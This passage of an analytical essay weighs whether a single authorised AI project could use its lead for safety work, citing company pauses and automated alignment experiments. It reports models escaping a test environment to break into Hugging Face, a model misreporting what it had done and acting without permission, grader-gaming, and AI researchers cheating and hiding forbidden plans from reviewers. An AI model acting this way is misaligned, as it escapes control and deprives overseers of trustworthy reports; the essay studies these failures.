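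If the host government seized the project, there might be no race, because nobody else would be close. The other founders could use the kill switches in MacAskill's design, but they would face much the same choice as China under Plan A. They would lose access to the best AI, and the host might already have copied the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that an intelligence explosion could turn even a six-month lead into an enormous difference in ability. Alignment would not protect the other members from whoever took control of the project. Kokotajlo also describes a war game in which developers aligned their AIs, but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe and many Americans tried to stop this and apparently failed.

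## What a careful leader could do with its lead

Supporters of a restriction expect the authorised project to slow down at the most dangerous moments and use the time to make its system safe. This works only if the project is ahead, its leaders are willing to give up some of the lead, and researchers manage to make the system safe in the extra time. If each step had a 70% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan would work about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). Nobody knows the real chances, but someone who finds every step plausible can still be too confident about the plan.

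### How much time a lead buys

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That fits the six-month gap Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. The true gap may be larger, because DeepSeek presumably compared V4 with public models, and Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful unreleased ones, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

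The gap between the leading American companies is harder to judge from outside, but it is probably smaller. Unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently produced major mathematical results. A company that stopped alone for three months might stay ahead of China but fall behind an American competitor. A project that included all the American companies could wait longer without falling behind, and an effective ban on everyone else would extend its lead further.

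Faster AI research changes what a lead is worth. Suppose the leader stops when its rival is six months behind, measured at the pace that was normal before AI helped much with research. If AI makes the rival *f* times as fast, it catches up in 6/*f* months. If AI also makes the leader's safety research *s* times as fast, the leader can do

(6 ÷ *f*) × *s* months

of safety research before the rival arrives, again measured at the old pace:

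| | Safety research at the old pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at the old pace | 6 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| Rival twice as fast | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Rival ten times as fast | 18 days | 5 weeks | 6 months |

This leaves out anything the rival copies from the leader. Even so, the table shows why MacAskill would rather use a lead late than early. A project that kept its best research models to itself might speed up its safety work tenfold while its rival only doubled its pace. The rival would then close a six-month lead in three months, but in that time the project would do two and a half years' worth of safety work. A lead is worth less if AI speeds up capabilities more than safety. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. If a rival had equally good tools and the leader's safety research had not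 sped up, the lead would give the leader only half as much useful time as before.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have held back

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its security. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept a large training run paused until 28 August.

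OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). After further tests, the company concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model on 3 September anyway, but it strengthened the safeguards and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

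Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due out in October, but OpenAI cancelled the release, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*, 28 September). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as after release, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

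OpenAI then turned to making later models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. It released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

Anthropic has also held back a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a system the company had no plans to release, though its staff used it heavily for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. Anthropic told Mills in November that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. By the end of the month it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

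The companies made sacrifices in taking these decisions. OpenAI, for example, gave up a finished product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Supporters of a single project can reasonably cite these decisions as evidence that a developer will act when its own tests reveal a serious fault.

A restriction requires more than that, however. OpenAI cancelled a release but kept working on more capable models, and with a superintelligence the danger could begin during training. Jain also explained that GPT-6.1 had got worse than its predecessor in two areas. A model slightly safer than the last one might have passed, even if both fell far short of the safety a much more powerful system would need.

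The companies also set their own standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, just as Astra approached the critical threshold, OpenAI was rewriting the safety framework that defined that threshold. A threshold is a weak constraint if the developer can change it on reaching it, though the framework may well have needed rewriting, since most of it dated from 2023. The same week, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

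The delays were also short. Anthropic's six-week delay would use between a quarter and a half of the lead that DeepSeek's estimate implies. The AI Futures Project wants to spend about five years at expert level.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI achieved in the seven weeks after GPT-6.1. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the released GPT-6.2 "pretty misaligned" because it is good at pleasing AI graders but often loses track of what the user wanted. This is one blogger's judgement, not a controlled test. If it is right, OpenAI fixed enough to release the model but did not solve the underlying problem.

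### Whether governments would be more patient

Samuel Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). An effective restriction would remove most of that pressure and fear. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer without close rivals also takes more care. So a secure monopoly would probably be willing to wait longer than the companies' behaviour suggests.

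An international project would also find it harder to rewrite its own rules. Under MacAskill's design, safety policy would need two thirds of the votes, so a chief executive could not relax it the week before a launch. OpenAI seems to see some need for outside decisions, since it has promised in a policy statement to support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

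But governments have their own reasons to hurry. After a dispute with Anthropic early in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). If development were restricted, no competitor could step in like this, so the project's scientists would have more leverage if they refused. However, the US government, which punished Anthropic, would also have the largest vote in MacAskill's project.

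A monopoly would also lose a useful pressure, the worry that unhappy staff will join a competitor. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Scientists who left the only legal project would have nowhere else to do frontier research, so its directors would have less reason to fear resignations.

The hardest decision would come when a system passed every test but its researchers were still worried. Neither company has publicly stopped development for that reason, so their record provides little evidence of what a group of governments would do. Freedman expects the length of companies' pauses to depend partly on how hard it is to verify alignment internally, and an international project would have the same difficulty.

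### AI systems that fix measurable faults

The best evidence that extra time could produce safety comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI systems to find training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

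For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the others. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions for training.

A separate program scored each method on three to five tests, by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

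(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80%, for example, would close half the gap. The program combined the scores by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

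The leading method for every fault also improved the model's score on a test that the AI researchers had not seen. Chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they usually helped in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The people's ideas addressed seven of the faults, and the best AI method outperformed them on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the AI systems, because they could learn from about 150 attempts at each fault, while each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. Still, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human one. Starting from a human idea did not improve the AI systems'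 results.

Another of their experiments comes closer to what an authorised project would have to do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

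This is encouraging if we hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of the people and systems trying to correct it.

Outside testers have also seen a developer fix a specific fault quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with some outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and received an updated version that refused all such requests.

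### Why a superintelligence may be different

All these successes depended on knowing what to measure. When Chen and colleagues let the AI researchers optimise a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so they normally used several. Nobody has a set of tests known to cover the ways a superintelligence could be dangerous. Some faults may not appear until a system is capable enough to exploit them.

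The tests also have to be quick. Five AI researchers could try 150 methods in two days because each attempt took less than two hours. If a fault appeared only when a model worked alone for long periods, and each attempt took a week, the same search would take 30 weeks, longer than the lead that DeepSeek's estimate implies. A project could run more attempts at once, but it would need more chips, and each attempt would have fewer earlier results to build on. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

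Improvements may not survive further training either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether theirs would last through extensive reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that companies use to make models more capable. OpenAI's experience gives some reason for concern. In one test, its older GPT-5.6 Sol model, without safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra much better at staying within the limits of its task. But less than four weeks after releasing Astra, the company shelved Astra's successor, partly because the new model had become worse at staying within those limits.

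A more capable system might also learn to pass the tests without becoming safe. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A lower rate of deception on a test is less reassuring if the model can tell when people are testing it.

Chen and colleagues caught the AI researchers themselves cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheats resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. However, the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the researchers' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say the systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a misaligned system that wanted its successor to share its aims would have a strong reason to do so.

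#### Mistakes that look like success

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AIs doing it were honest. Much of the work consists of vague tasks that are hard for people to check, such as deciding whether an experiment supports a claim about future systems. The AIs could make mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors noticed, and everyone could wrongly conclude that the next system was safe.

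This would be worse than finding no solution, because the project would go ahead with false confidence. If it knew it had failed, it could keep waiting as long as the ban on its rivals held. The danger also builds up if each generation of AI aligns the next. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a serious unnoticed mistake, ten steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

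Catching such mistakes requires good judgement about research, and AI systems seem much weaker at this than at improving test scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers strongly and confidently preferred one.

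The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues put human researchers at 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Its score rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different research questions.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of how well AI works on its own. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, but there is no sign yet that judgement improves automatically as models get better at other work.

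Human judgement is not a very firm standard either. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. If experts often disagree about which safety research is promising, a project's directors could easily find some who thought the evidence was good enough to continue.

### Help from stronger models, or a gamble on them

Supporters of a single project can read these experiments as early evidence for their plan. AI systems already find better fixes for known faults than people do in a working day, and at a small fraction of the cost. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people's research judgement too. A project allowed to build those models could use them during its slowdown and study the kind of system it eventually had to align, while researchers under a pause could do neither.

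Supporters of a pause would reply that much of this help is already available. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, and the small-model experiments used very little compute. An H200, the chip that Chen and colleagues used, is about as fast as an H100, so half an hour of training takes at most

10¹⁵ × 1,800 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

All 1,601 attempts would total about 3 × 10²¹, less than a third of the amount at which the draft requires developers to report a single training run. Researchers could therefore continue this kind of work through a long pause if officials accepted that it made models safer and not more capable.

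The disagreement is then about what stronger models would add. They might have the judgement that today's systems lack, but people would have to decide whether to trust it, and this gets harder as the models surpass them. MIRI's supporters see relying on these models as a gamble, because the project would have to build more dangerous systems before anyone knew whether their help was reliable. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months cuts the risk from 80% to 29% in the favourable case, but this assumes that safety research works.

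Before anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers could test part of that assumption by planting serious errors in alignment studies and counting how many the AI researchers and their human reviewers miss. If they missed many, a project would have little reason to trust its conclusion that a system was safe. A low miss rate would strengthen the case for a project, though the test would cover only the kinds of error people had thought to plant.
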